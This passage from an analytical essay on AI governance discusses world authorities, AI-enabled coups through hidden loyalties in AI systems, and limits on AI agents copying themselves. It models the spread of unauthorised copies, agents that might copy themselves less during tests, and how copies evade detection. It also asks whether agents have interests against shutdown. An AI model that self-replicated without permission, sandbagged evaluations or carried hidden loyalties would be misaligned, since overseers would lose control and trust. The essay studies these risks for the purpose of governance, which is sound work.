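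All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Besides redirecting selection, a singleton could end arms races and prevent a scramble for space that would waste most of the resources the settlers were competing for. But as Bostrom (1998) acknowledged on a mailing list, the concept doesn't specify what the coordination is for, so a regime that efficiently pursued a terrible goal would still count as a singleton.

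A singleton that settled other stars would also have to keep its distant colonies from competing with one another. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying settlement until this works reliably. Instilling that desire would also make a bad singleton very hard to escape.

### Permanent tyranny

Bad governments seldom last forever today because other countries exist. Bostrom lists several ways other countries help: rivals overtake a state that ruins its economy, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and better-run countries inspire reform or revolution. Other states may also invade. None of this can happen under a single world authority, because there are no other countries.

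A simple model shows how much it matters whether a tyranny can fall. Suppose a good government has a 0.1% chance of becoming a tyranny each year, and a tyranny has a 1% chance of falling each year. Over many centuries, a country would spend about 9% of its time under tyranny. If a tyranny can't fall, the chance that one has taken over reaches 63% after 1,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty. A world authority would therefore need to become steadily safer over time, rather than just match the safety of a good democracy today.

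AI may make a single world authority less safe, because a ruler with AI soldiers and officials no longer depends on people who might refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways someone could exploit this. A head of state could insist on AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could hide a loyalty to himself inside a system that appears to serve the public, and the system might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computers.

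Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful capabilities. These measures work only if someone independent can check them. In a divided world, other countries can respond if a coup takes one country. If a world authority controls all the important AI systems, one successful coup is enough to take control of the whole world.

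A singleton could also form without anyone voting for it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers what happens if the first project to build AGI quickly goes on to superintelligence. The project might automate most of the economy, build an army and stop everyone else from catching up, and whoever governed it would govern the world. MacAskill and Hadshar think this outcome depends on how fast and how concentrated progress is, and they don't claim it is the most likely one. They would still rather have several democracies run such a project than one country or a company, because a company's board has never had to restrain a ruler.

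### Stagnation and uncorrected mistakes

A well-meaning authority could also fail by slowly getting worse. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that some systems improve with age while others decay. Life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms grow old and die. Large computer programs become tangled and harder to change, until eventually someone discards them and starts again. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Hanson also cites a 2023 study by Scheffer and colleagues that found premodern states became more fragile as they aged.

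Hanson asks which kind of system a world government would be but doesn't claim to know. Most of his examples of decay had competitors that could replace them. A decaying singleton would have none, so it might last much longer than an old firm would. If it broke up, the competition it was meant to control would begin again. But decay would also weaken a tyranny, so anyone who is sure that every government decays has reason to doubt that a bad one would last forever.

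Hanson worries more about an effective government with the wrong goal. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he observes that governments now seem to get less competent as they get larger, so a world government probably wouldn't last long. That might change under "futarchy", a system he invented in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at suppressing rivals while the population slowly shrank towards extinction. Better methods of government would make a good singleton more useful, but also make mistakes about its goals harder to undo.

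### War on the way to dominance

Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would be especially dangerous while its opponents still had significant power. MacAskill and Hadshar think that even before such an attempt, countries outside a leading AGI project could steal its model, skip safety work to catch up, or attack its data centres because they feared that the project would soon rule them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing detailed plans for such events, including military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.

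MacAskill and Hadshar would offer outsiders a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easy to deliver early, but the assurances face the commitment problem Fearon described, because the project would be promising not to use a power that nobody could later stop it from using.

### Calculating when a singleton is worth the risk

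Suppose a good singleton is worth 1, and a bad one is worth 0, as is a catastrophe on the way to creating it. Let *v* be the value of continued competition, *g* the chance that a singleton turns out good, and *s* the chance of reaching one without catastrophe. Trying to create a singleton is then better than letting competition continue only if

*g* × *s* > *v*

If *v* is 0.3 and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, *g* must be above 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, to justify the attempt. At the same risk, if *v* is above 0.8, the attempt wouldn't be justified even if the singleton were certain to be good.

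An attempt might also fail and leave the world as it was. That outcome involves no loss in this model, so it doesn't change the required chance as long as success remains four times as likely as catastrophe.

A bad singleton may well be worse than nothing, for example if it kept huge numbers of people or digital minds in misery. If it is worth −*b*, then *g* must be above

(*v*/*s* + *b*) / (1 + *b*)

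If a bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good (*b* = 1), the required chance rises from 37.5% to about 69%.

| Value of continued competition | Bad singleton worth 0 | Worth −0.5 | Worth −1 | Worth −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 41.7% | 56.3% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 37.5% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 92.5% |

(The entries are the lowest acceptable chances that the singleton is good, with a 20% chance of catastrophe on the way.)

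The last column hardly depends on how good or bad competition is, so a strategist who fears a cruel regime will learn little from better forecasts of selection. That strategist needs to know how reliably anyone can build a good authority.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. If a bad singleton contained as much suffering as a good one contained happiness, *b* would be between 4 and 10, and the required chance between 87.5% and 94%. But he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. For example, *b* might be close to 0 if a vain dictator left most of the universe empty.

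The calculation also treats competition as the only alternative to a planned singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will form eventually, though he allows that resistance could make this less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one forms even if nobody plans it, and that an unplanned singleton has only a 10% chance of being good. With *b* at 0 again, doing nothing is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the required chance for a planned singleton falls from 37.5% to 22.5%. The case for planning one is therefore much stronger if the alternative is a singleton that the winner of a war or a technology race designs alone.

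Nobody can measure these numbers, but the model still helps with choosing members. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies, partly because of a survey of 24 countries. Among all respondents, 64% thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Excluding other countries may make both a good outcome and a war more likely.

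Suppose a small coalition has *g* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.6, while a broad one has *g* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8. If bad singletons are worth 0, the broad coalition is better, with a value of 0.40 against 0.36 for the small one. If bad singletons are worth −1, the small coalition is better, with 0.12 against 0 for the broad one, but continued competition, worth 0.3, is better than either.

### An authority with only a few tasks

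Bostrom notes that a singleton could be a fairly minimal structure that lets people experiment and intervenes only when a development threatens its constitution. Such an authority might do no more than prevent aggression and stop runaway reproduction. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that the world is so diverse that almost any major global policy would severely harm some groups. A minimal singleton would answer much of this objection, because a ban on conquest leaves most of that diversity alone.

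Whether these two tasks would restrain selection enough depends on what the strategist wants to protect. They would keep the spenders alive and let them keep their property. But they wouldn't stop the reinvestors' wealth from growing faster, since wealth can grow without any increase in the number of agents, so the spenders' share would still fall to about 10% after 240 years. Preserving that share would require a tax or a limit on growth, and an authority that imposed either would no longer be minimal.

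The authority would also need far more power than its short list of tasks suggests. To find unauthorised copies, it would have to know what was running on every large computer, and to prevent aggression, it would have to be able to defeat anyone. A ruler who captured it could use both powers for other purposes. Hanson raises a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He guesses that central powers strong enough to limit competition would freeze society's values much sooner than competition would.

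An authority could have a still narrower purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. This could delay agents that can survive on their own, but it wouldn't settle which traits competition should reward once development resumed.

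### Dividing control

Another approach is to give an authority great power but require several parties to agree before it can use that power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed example, which MacAskill modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States and eight allies, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, would found the project. All members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside it.

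The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most things alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI or whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part of them. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres. These physical controls matter more than the voting rules, because a country that had seized the only AGI could ignore a vote.

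MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the benefit by supposing that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four such leaders would have to conspire, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that their ambitions are unrelated, but the same war or panic might affect all of them. Even a 2% chance of a crisis that turned all four into autocrats would raise the risk more than tenfold.

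Dividing control also makes it harder to fix mistakes. Suppose that each of the nine founders independently has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse of the project. The United States and at least five others would have to agree, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. Now suppose that the project has given its AI the wrong values, and that each founder independently has a 20% chance of opposing the correction. The United States could block it alone, as could any four founders, so the correction has about a 25% chance of failing. Similar vetoes could delay action against a fast-growing population of agents. The founders could reduce this problem by letting a few of them stop a system quickly while requiring broad agreement to restart it.

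A divided authority could itself come under selection. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that if every person had a vote, a country could take control by creating digital citizens or raising children faster than the others. They would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance, although those shares might eventually bear no relation to where people lived. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on their note, objects that the fastest-growing faction inside each democracy could still take over that country's votes. Fixing votes between countries doesn't help unless the countries also deal with runaway reproduction at home.

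### Setting an end date

Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. They would wait because people will know more by then and will have AI to help them.

Suspending slow selection for five years has little direct effect. In the earlier example, the spenders' share falls only from 50% to about 48.9% in that time, so the suspension would save them about one percentage point. An interim authority is much more useful if agents are reproducing weekly, or if someone would otherwise make an irreversible decision during those years, such as claiming most of space.

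An end date also needs a means of enforcement. By the time the treaty expired, the project might be the strongest power in the world, and its leaders could declare an emergency and stay in power. A promise to renegotiate is especially weak, because the existing arrangement may continue if the talks fail. It would be safer for the authority's systems to stop working unless enough members renewed them, with the members holding the keys from the start. But if the authority was all that held back a dangerous population of agents, letting it lapse could be a disaster, and everyone would know this during the talks.

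None of these designs is ready for use, and MacAskill says many details of his own are surely wrong. He still thinks good versions are worth working out now, in case a shock suddenly makes leaders willing to create one. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars. A government that set up a world authority in the weeks after an AI disaster would have little time to add vetoes, audits or an end date, and its first design might be permanent.

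## Limiting the copying of AI agents

Some researchers would control selection by deciding which AI agents can reproduce, a much narrower power than a world authority would have. Selection requires some agents to be copied more than others. If honest and dishonest agents leave two copies each, their shares of the population stay the same, however large it becomes.

A useful limit on copying has to stop agents from gaining extra copies through traits nobody wants. A cap on the total number of agents does not do this by itself, and it could make matters worse, because if there is room for only a million agents, one variant can spread only by displacing another.

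### What counts as a copy

An operator may start 10,000 copies of an agent for a job and switch them all off when it ends. These copies leave no descendants, but selection can still act through the operator's choice of which version to start next time. Researchers deliberately apply this kind of selection in neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* explains that a separate algorithm copies and mutates the networks, while their performance on a task determines how well they reproduce.

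An agent copies itself on its own authority if it finds a machine and starts the copy without anyone's permission. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans until they can replicate without any human help. That may be right about evolution without human involvement, but people could also lose control by approving too much copying.

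Permission can also be ambiguous. An operator might let an agent start five helpers and let each helper do the same. That makes 155 helpers after three rounds and about 12 million after ten, and the operator probably didn't mean to authorise them all. The operator could prevent this by setting a single budget for the whole job that every new helper draws on and that expires when the job ends.

A rule that only counted agents would not account for traits that spread without creating a new agent. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* distinguishes replication, the copying of genetic information, from reproduction, the making of offspring. The two are easy to separate in software. A fine-tune passes on a model's weights with some changes, and a merge combines the weights of several models. A prompt or a memory file can give a new habit to an agent that is already running, much as ideas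 spread through the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

### When a line of copies dies out

Mathematicians describe unauthorised copying with a branching process. Each agent makes a random number of further copies, independently of the others, and *m* is the average number. If *m* is below 1, the line eventually dies out, and its average total size, including the first agent, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

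This comes to 10 agents if *m* is 0.9 and 100 if *m* is 0.99. Individual lines vary widely around these averages. If the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of many independent, individually unlikely events usually do, then when *m* is 0.99 about 37% of lines end without any copies, while about one in 60 grows past 1,000 agents.

If *m* is above 1, the line may never die out. For Poisson copying, the chance *s* that it survives forever is the positive solution of

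1 − *s* = e^(−*ms*)

At *m* = 1.1, *s* is about 18%. The other 82% of lines die out by chance, usually while they are still small.

Enforcement works by lowering *m*. In the table, each agent would make ten copies if nobody interfered, and the authorities block some share of those attempts. One copy in a million is also accidentally altered in a way that lets it evade the limit.

| Attempts blocked | Average further copies (*m*) | Average size of a line | Chance that a line never dies out | Chance of an altered copy among 1,000 lines |
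|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 91% | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 90.1% | 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| 89% | 1.1 | No finite average | 18% | Nearly certain |
| 80% | 2 | No finite average | 80% | Nearly certain |

Lowering the share of copying attempts blocked by two percentage points can turn a line of agents that would die out after about ten members into one with a real chance of lasting forever. More capable agents also require stricter enforcement. If each agent would make 100 copies when left alone, more than 99% of attempts must be blocked to ensure that the line dies out.

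The last column shows why it's dangerous to keep *m* only just below 1. If *u* is the chance that a copy is altered, a line produces on average

*u* × *m*/(1 − *m*)

altered copies. Raising *m* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases copying by a tenth but multiplies the altered copies by eleven, because each line lasts so much longer. Most altered copies would still fail. If they averaged 1.1 further copies each, about 18% of them would found a line that never died out.

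In the model, control over copying doesn't have to be perfect. Blocking 95% of attempts ends every unaltered line, and most lines end before anything can evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete", because anything less favours the agents that evade it. This is stricter than the model requires, but the institute is right that a limit needs a wide margin, since nobody would know the true value of *u*. An agent that could deliberately redesign its copies might also get round the limit far more often than one time in a million.

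Real copying would break the model's other assumptions too. Copies would share weaknesses and strengths, so one good security update might stop thousands at once, and one newly discovered flaw in common server software could raise *m* for all of them. A large outbreak is also easier to notice than a small one. No line grows forever, because machines run out, so "never dies out" means that a line grows until something other than luck stops it.

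### Proposals for a limit

Müller and colleagues cite recent evaluations suggesting that some AI systems can already copy themselves without permission, though people still provide most of what the copies would need to keep running.

Their original paper asked governments to "gate replication" and "treat model variants as genetic material", according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. Gating means that a human must approve any step by which an agent deploys or hosts itself, according to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* in The Brighter Side of News. Treating variants as genetic material means recording where each one came from and reviewing merges and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. Gating controls how many copies there are. Controlling what they inherit is harder, because a reviewer can't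 yet read an adapter's effects from its weights and has to rely on tests that may miss rare behaviour.

Rana and Singh would have regulators assess five properties of a whole system, including the tools and memory around the model:

- whether it can start new instances by itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions;
- whether anything varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
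- what rewards some variants over others, for instance sales, test scores or success at evasion;
- what it can reach, such as cloud services, robots or an institution's internal procedures.

A system that scores high on only one property may be harmless. For example, a company's chatbot may have a long memory but no way to start a copy of itself. The combination of properties matters, and Rana and Singh sum up the assessment as a test of whether a system can "become a lineage". They would extend lineage records to cover deployment settings and the reward models used in training.

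Rana and Singh would also set conditions for release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would run in isolated environments, and an independent party would log their riskiest actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and it would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions without numbers. A regulator could use *m* from the branching model as one threshold. Testers could estimate it in a sealed network with ordinary defences running, and refuse release if it came anywhere near 1. An agent that recognised the test might copy itself less than it could, so a low result would be weaker evidence than a high one.

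Scientists from China and the West proposed a stricter rule after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should not be "able to" copy or improve themselves unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Governments would register models above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not break the rule. The World Economic Forum (2025) also gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of a line that AI systems must not cross.

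The words "able to" make the Beijing rule very demanding. A capable coding agent can rent a server and move files, which are most of the skills it needs to copy itself. If the evaluations Müller and colleagues cite are sound, some existing systems may already violate the rule. A rule about what agents are permitted to do and what access they have would be easier to apply than one about what they are able to do.

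### What developers have adopted

Developers' own safety policies are less strict. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compares twelve of these policies and lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that only some developers evaluate. The coding company Magic has the clearest threshold. A model reaches it if, when given access to its own weights and told to replicate, it could support itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself. Magic would then have to strengthen its protections, but the policy wouldn't limit how many copies Magic or its customers ran.

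OpenAI put autonomous replication in a "research category" in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that capabilities in this category could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, argues that replication belongs at the top level and that a company must also prepare for dangers it can't yet describe in detail. Selection theory supports that objection, since the harm may come from traits the first copies lack. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

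Google DeepMind (2024) included autonomy as a risk domain in the first version of its framework. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has no separate capability level for self-replication. It does set a level for models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them undermine human control, and it notes that its security measures also guard against a model smuggling out its own weights. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, lists self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control that developers must assess.

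### Finding the copies

A company can count the agents on its own servers, but finding unauthorised copies elsewhere is much harder, partly because they would be rare. Imagine ten million agents running on rented machines, of which 100 are unauthorised. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one legitimate agent in a thousand would raise about 10,000 alarms, only about 1% of them genuine. A cloud provider that switched off every flagged agent would soon lose customers. Signatures would help, because a provider could refuse to run any agent without a valid one, but an agent could still steal a signature or use machines that don't check for one.

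Removal also has to be extremely thorough. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that a group of scientists has called for red lines that trigger the immediate termination of an AI system "including all copies". If there are 1,000 copies and inspectors have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, they have a 63% chance of missing at least one. The survivors would also tend to be the copies that hid best, so a detector that once blocked 91% of attempts might later block only 89%.

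Inspectors can tolerate missing a few copies if *m* stays low, because the remaining lines will probably die out. That favours measures that make further copying harder, such as securing servers and checking who pays for them, over a single campaign to find every agent.

### Published weights

Nobody can control who copies a model once its developer has published the weights. A user who wants the agent to copy itself can remove any safeguards the developer added. Regulators would have to act earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish, or later, through the companies that rent out computers.

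Read strictly, the Beijing rule would prohibit publishing any model that can copy itself with ordinary tools. Researchers and small companies, who can now study and adapt such models without asking permission, would lose a great deal. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, lets the company accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. A compromise would be to delay publication until providers had tested their defences against the model, but this works only while those defences improve faster than the models do.

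### States that don't comply

A state might tolerate self-copying agents because it wanted them as cyberweapons or didn't want to pay for enforcement. If agents can move across borders, its choice affects everyone. In the earlier example, enforcement that blocked 95% of attempts everywhere kept *m* at 0.5. If copies land on machines at random, *m* rises above 1 once countries that block nothing have about 5% of the machines the agents can reach. At 20%, *m* is 2.4. If agents sought out the unguarded machines, *m* would rise above 1 at an even smaller share.

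The Beijing statement proposes giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet a common standard. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that an international body could help develop ways to verify compliance. The threat of losing customers abroad might persuade a country that exports AI services to comply. It would probably do little to stop a secret military programme, and the countries with the largest markets would be the hardest to punish. A limit with no exceptions would need something close to a global enforcer, which would bring its own dangers.

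Complying countries can still secure their own machines and restrict connections to networks where outbreaks persist. This could confine the agents to a small part of the world's computing power, though it wouldn't eradicate them. Countries without malaria contain the occasional imported case in a similar way.

### The cost to businesses

AI agents are profitable in large part because their owners can run many copies. If a model costs $1 billion to train and its owner runs 10,000 copies continuously for a year, training adds about $11 to the cost of each hour of work. With a million copies, it adds about 11 cents. A low cap on authorised copies would therefore make many services unaffordable, and a company that ignored the cap could undercut everyone who obeyed it.

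Requiring approval prevents much less useful copying, because an operator can approve any copy it has a use for. But people can't judge each copy separately. If a million agents were each replaced by a new copy every ten minutes, they would need more than 50 billion approvals a year. People would have to approve budgets for whole jobs instead, and they might grow careless. Requiring every budget to have a maximum size and an end date would at least limit the damage from a careless approval.

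### What the agents might be owed

These proposals treat agents as property. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, defines a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. If some agents are digital minds, a ban on copying might wrong them. People usually regard the freedom to have children as a basic right, and an agent might value its copies for similar reasons.

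Comparing copying to having children has limits, because a child takes years to grow up and may reject its parents' views, whereas a copy starts with its original's abilities and opinions. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could quickly multiply to vastly outnumber humans, which would greatly strengthen their combined claims on resources. Ten doublings would turn one agent into 1,024, enough to outvote a town of 1,000 people if each agent had a vote.

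One possible rule would make an agent's copies share its single vote and require the agent to set aside money to support each copy. The agent could then copy itself without gaining power over others or leaving them to pay for the copies. The rule seems fair while the copies are nearly identical, but it becomes less fair as they learn different things and start to disagree.

Any such rule also needs a way to count minds. One program may serve a thousand customers at once, and it's unclear whether that makes one mind or a thousand. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) asks whether living the same conscious life *N* times is worth about *N* times as much as living it once, or only about the same. A ban on exact duplicates loses very little if the repeats add almost no value, but it could prevent an enormous number of worthwhile lives if each repeat is worth about as much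 as the first. That possibility supports creating more minds in general, but it doesn't give any particular agent a right to fill the world with its own copies.

Shutting down existing copies raises a more serious objection than refusing to make new ones, because existing copies may have interests. Regulators could reduce the possible harm by securely storing the weights and memories of the copies they stop. A stored agent can't reproduce, and people could run it again if they later decided that stopping it was wrong.

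## Testing whether good values can survive open competition

Limits on copying and a world authority would both be less necessary if agents with good values could compete successfully without them. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether they can. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering, and he assumes that a good long-run future requires agents who care about these things to keep some power. He worries that whenever agents can trade a little goodness for a little power, those who do will gain an advantage. This worry covers several problems, which have different solutions.

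### Four versions of the problem

Human workers will probably lose to machines. Carlsmith thinks that, once technology matures, AI systems will do almost every kind of work more efficiently than biological humans. He points out that expecting a lasting demand for human priests and poets, as some people do, assumes that humans will still be able to pay for them. Human values could still survive. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents set its purpose according to their values, and the children benefit. AI systems could likewise do all the work for purposes that reflect human values.

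Directing AI in this way may be expensive. Developers would have to solve technical alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals they intend, and goodness may be harder to aim at than something easy to measure, such as clicks. Schaeffer (2025), summarising a shorter version of the talk in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, notes that an aligned system might take longer to develop or cost more to deploy. A developer who skipped this work would then have an advantage.

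Competition can also leave every competitor worse off. Suppose two states each have an income of 100 and spend 30 of it on weapons, because neither dares to fall behind. If both cut their spending to 5, the military balance stays the same and each has 25 more to spend on other things. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems like this one, because everybody wants a solution and because better technology may make promises more credible.

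Finally, good values may themselves be a handicap that technical alignment would not remove. Suppose two companies each have an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. If one owner refuses to lie or exploit people, her AI will refuse too, and her company will miss out on any profit the other makes by doing so.

Carlsmith's extreme example is the locusts described earlier, which pursue expansion for its own sake and won't bargain. An agent that wants paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, gathers resources for later use, so it would rather not waste them. But a locust might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster.

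### Copying a rival's strategy

There is a general argument that most values carry no such handicap. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1%, the humans could divide into 99 equal groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Each group can do whatever the AI does to gain influence, so each should end up with as much as the AI, and humans should keep about 99%.

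Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, credits this argument to Jessica Taylor and spells out its premise: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from a mathematical argument that in some games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy instead.

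The spenders' share of resources shrank in the earlier example because they spent as they went. If they instead reinvested everything for 500 years, as their rivals do, they would still own half of all resources rather than 1%, and would have about 96 times as much to spend.

Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) makes the related argument that evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such, because anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish agents. But a patient fanatic has the same reasons, so the argument gives only limited support to Christiano's prediction that the future will be much more altruistic than the present.

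Waiting to spend preserves the spenders' share only if growth has stopped by the time they start, or if their rivals also start to spend. If the spenders start in year 500 while the reinvestors keep growing, the spenders' share falls just as it would have if they had spent from the beginning, to 29% by year 600.

### How long a value can wait

Competition for space might eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart at the same moment, spread in all directions and keep every star they reach first. If one is slower by a small fraction *ε*, the region it reaches first is a sphere with a radius of about 5/*ε* light-years.

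| How much slower | Radius of the region it reaches first | What the region includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light-years | A tiny part of the Milky Way |
| One part in a million | 5 million light-years | About half of the Milky Way and a few nearby galaxies |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light-years | Many millions of galaxies |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | About half of everything within reach |

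A civilisation that wants to fill its galaxies with happy lives could send out probes that only expand at first, with instructions to create those lives later. If carrying the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the civilisation would still get about half of everything. But if locusts could gain 1% in speed by burning whole galaxies, a civilisation that refused to burn them would be confined to its own neighbourhood. It could burn galaxies too and stop when few were left to reach, but by then it would have destroyed much of what it wanted to use.

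The speed of light limits how large the gap can be. Probes that travel at 99.9999% of that speed are at most about one part in a million slower than a rival's, although the rival could still save time by building new probes faster. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how the physics would turn out.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, and infers that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 20% estimate seems too low, because defence protects only what a group already holds, and the locusts in the table win by arriving first.

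The same reader worries about a race to launch probes, which would disadvantage people who want to reflect first. The model above suggests that this disadvantage could be large. If both civilisations travel at almost the speed of light, one that starts five years late gets about a quarter of the reachable universe instead of half, and one that starts ten years late finds all other stars already taken.

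A patient group's values must also survive every upgrade while it waits. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't mind what their successors value can save the resources others spend on preventing change. Suppose the group holds half of all resources and replaces its AI systems every five years, and checking the new systems carefully lowers its annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points. After 500 years, its share has fallen to about 39%. If it skips the checks and each replacement has a 1% chance of losing the group's values, it keeps half of all resources but has only about a 37% chance of still holding those values.

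A rival that is content with any powerful successor avoids both losses. An agent's values may therefore always affect how well it competes, even among agents sensible enough to save first and spend later. The same problem applies to harmful goals, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would also have to make sure its successors wanted them.

Carlsmith admits that it's a slight cheat to choose locusts, the most dangerous rival among all conceivable value systems, because real competition may never produce them. But an agent doesn't have to be a pure locust to have an advantage. If agents that value power a little for its own sake do slightly better, selection could gradually strengthen that tendency.

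### Where strategy-stealing fails

Christiano doesn't think his assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He still considers it a good enough approximation to act on while people study those failures. He regards unsolved technical alignment as the most important failure, but several others would remain even if developers solved alignment.

Some values require spending resources now. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to the long-term future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of long-term influence rises to about 9%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority could recover some of its lost influence by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

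How much a value loses by spending now depends on whether the cost grows with wealth. Suppose two groups start with 100 units each and earn 10% a year, and one of them spends 1 unit every year on keeping humans alive and well. After *t* years, that group has

10 + 90 × 1.1^*t*

units, while its rival has 100 × 1.1^*t*. Its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there, because the fixed cost becomes trivial as the group grows richer, whereas the earlier spenders' cost grew with their wealth. Care for a fixed number of humans could therefore survive centuries of competition, provided that their number and their needs don't grow as fast as the economy.

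Some values rule out tactics that would help an agent compete. Christiano imagines that 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't copy this threat because they want the world to survive. Agents that don't care whether they destroy the world can also take productive risks that cautious ones avoid. He thinks this recklessness is probably a minor problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

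The starting position matters because copying a rival's strategy only preserves a group's share of resources. A group with good values and 1% of resources can expect to end up with 1%. It may do worse, because a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not always the other way round. For example, trading mainly with people who share one's values works much better for common values than for rare ones. A majority can also stop a minority from doing harm instead of relying on copying. But if a small group could win with a surprise attack, even a 99% majority would not be safe.

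An AI with good values can also be easier to attack. If it cares about humans, it has to protect their fragile bodies, so an enemy can gain leverage by threatening to release a plague. If its goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, the enemy can instead manipulate that person. People could guard against manipulation by avoiding almost all contact with others, but few would accept that. Christiano thinks putting humans in storage and reviving them later would be workable as an extreme measure.

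Finally, some goals are easier to pursue than others. It may be easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue something subtler. Institutions may find it easier to pursue goals they can measure. Agents that can write their goals down precisely may also find it easier to compromise and act as one than humans, who may take longer to agree on how to govern a joint project.

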